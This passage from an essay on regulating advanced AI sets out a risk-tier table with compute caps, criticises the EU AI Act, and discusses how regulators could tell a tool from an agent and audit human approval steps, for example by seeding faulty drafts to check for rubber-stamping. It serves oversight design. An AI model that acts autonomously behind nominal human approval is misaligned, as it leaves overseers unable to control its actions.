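|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch nobody can remove |
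| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Banned | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap |

The caps in the last row are the easiest part to enforce, because few companies make the chips and regulators can measure how much computing is used. But the caps are based on size, and the health department's tool takes the same amount of computing to train whether or not it can send email, so a cap applies equally to both versions.

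The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts systems by risk, banning the riskiest and placing light or no duties on the least risky. Aguirre objects that it does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, exempts military AI and has little power over American firms. He wants the United States and China each to decide against building superintelligence, and then to agree on limits that both can verify.

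### How a regulator could tell a tool from an agent

Google Maps was Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, yet Gwern calls it a possible "secret agent". Google wants more use and more advertising revenue, and Gwern assumes that it constantly tests variations on users and keeps those that work. Drivers following the directions change the traffic, and the new traffic data goes back into the program. Although the software only draws routes, the software and the company together choose outputs for their effects. A regulator could not learn this from the program's display alone and would have to ask how the company picks each new version.

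Under Aguirre's tests, a system has strong autonomy if it can do long, complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or "can easily be made to" do them. To count as passive, its autonomy must remain very limited even after modest modification. An inspector could test this by giving a few competent engineers a week to try to turn the model into an agent.

The influenza tool would probably fail such a test even while it only displayed text, because one script was enough to convert it. Most products built on a capable general model would probably fail too. Applied strictly, the rule favours models that lack the skills for long tasks, and developers would have to accept the loss of ability that comes from removing those skills. A regulator could instead judge the installed system with its actual permissions. Many more useful products would pass, but the owner could change the result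 afterwards by connecting an email account.

An inspector can at least examine the installed system, by listing every action that the surrounding software allows without approval and reading the records of the actions that need it. If one official approved 600 messages in an hour, each got an average of six seconds, and the approval step was a formality. The inspector could also add some faulty drafts to the queue and count how many the official stops. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the system is acting on its own, regardless of the terms of its licence.
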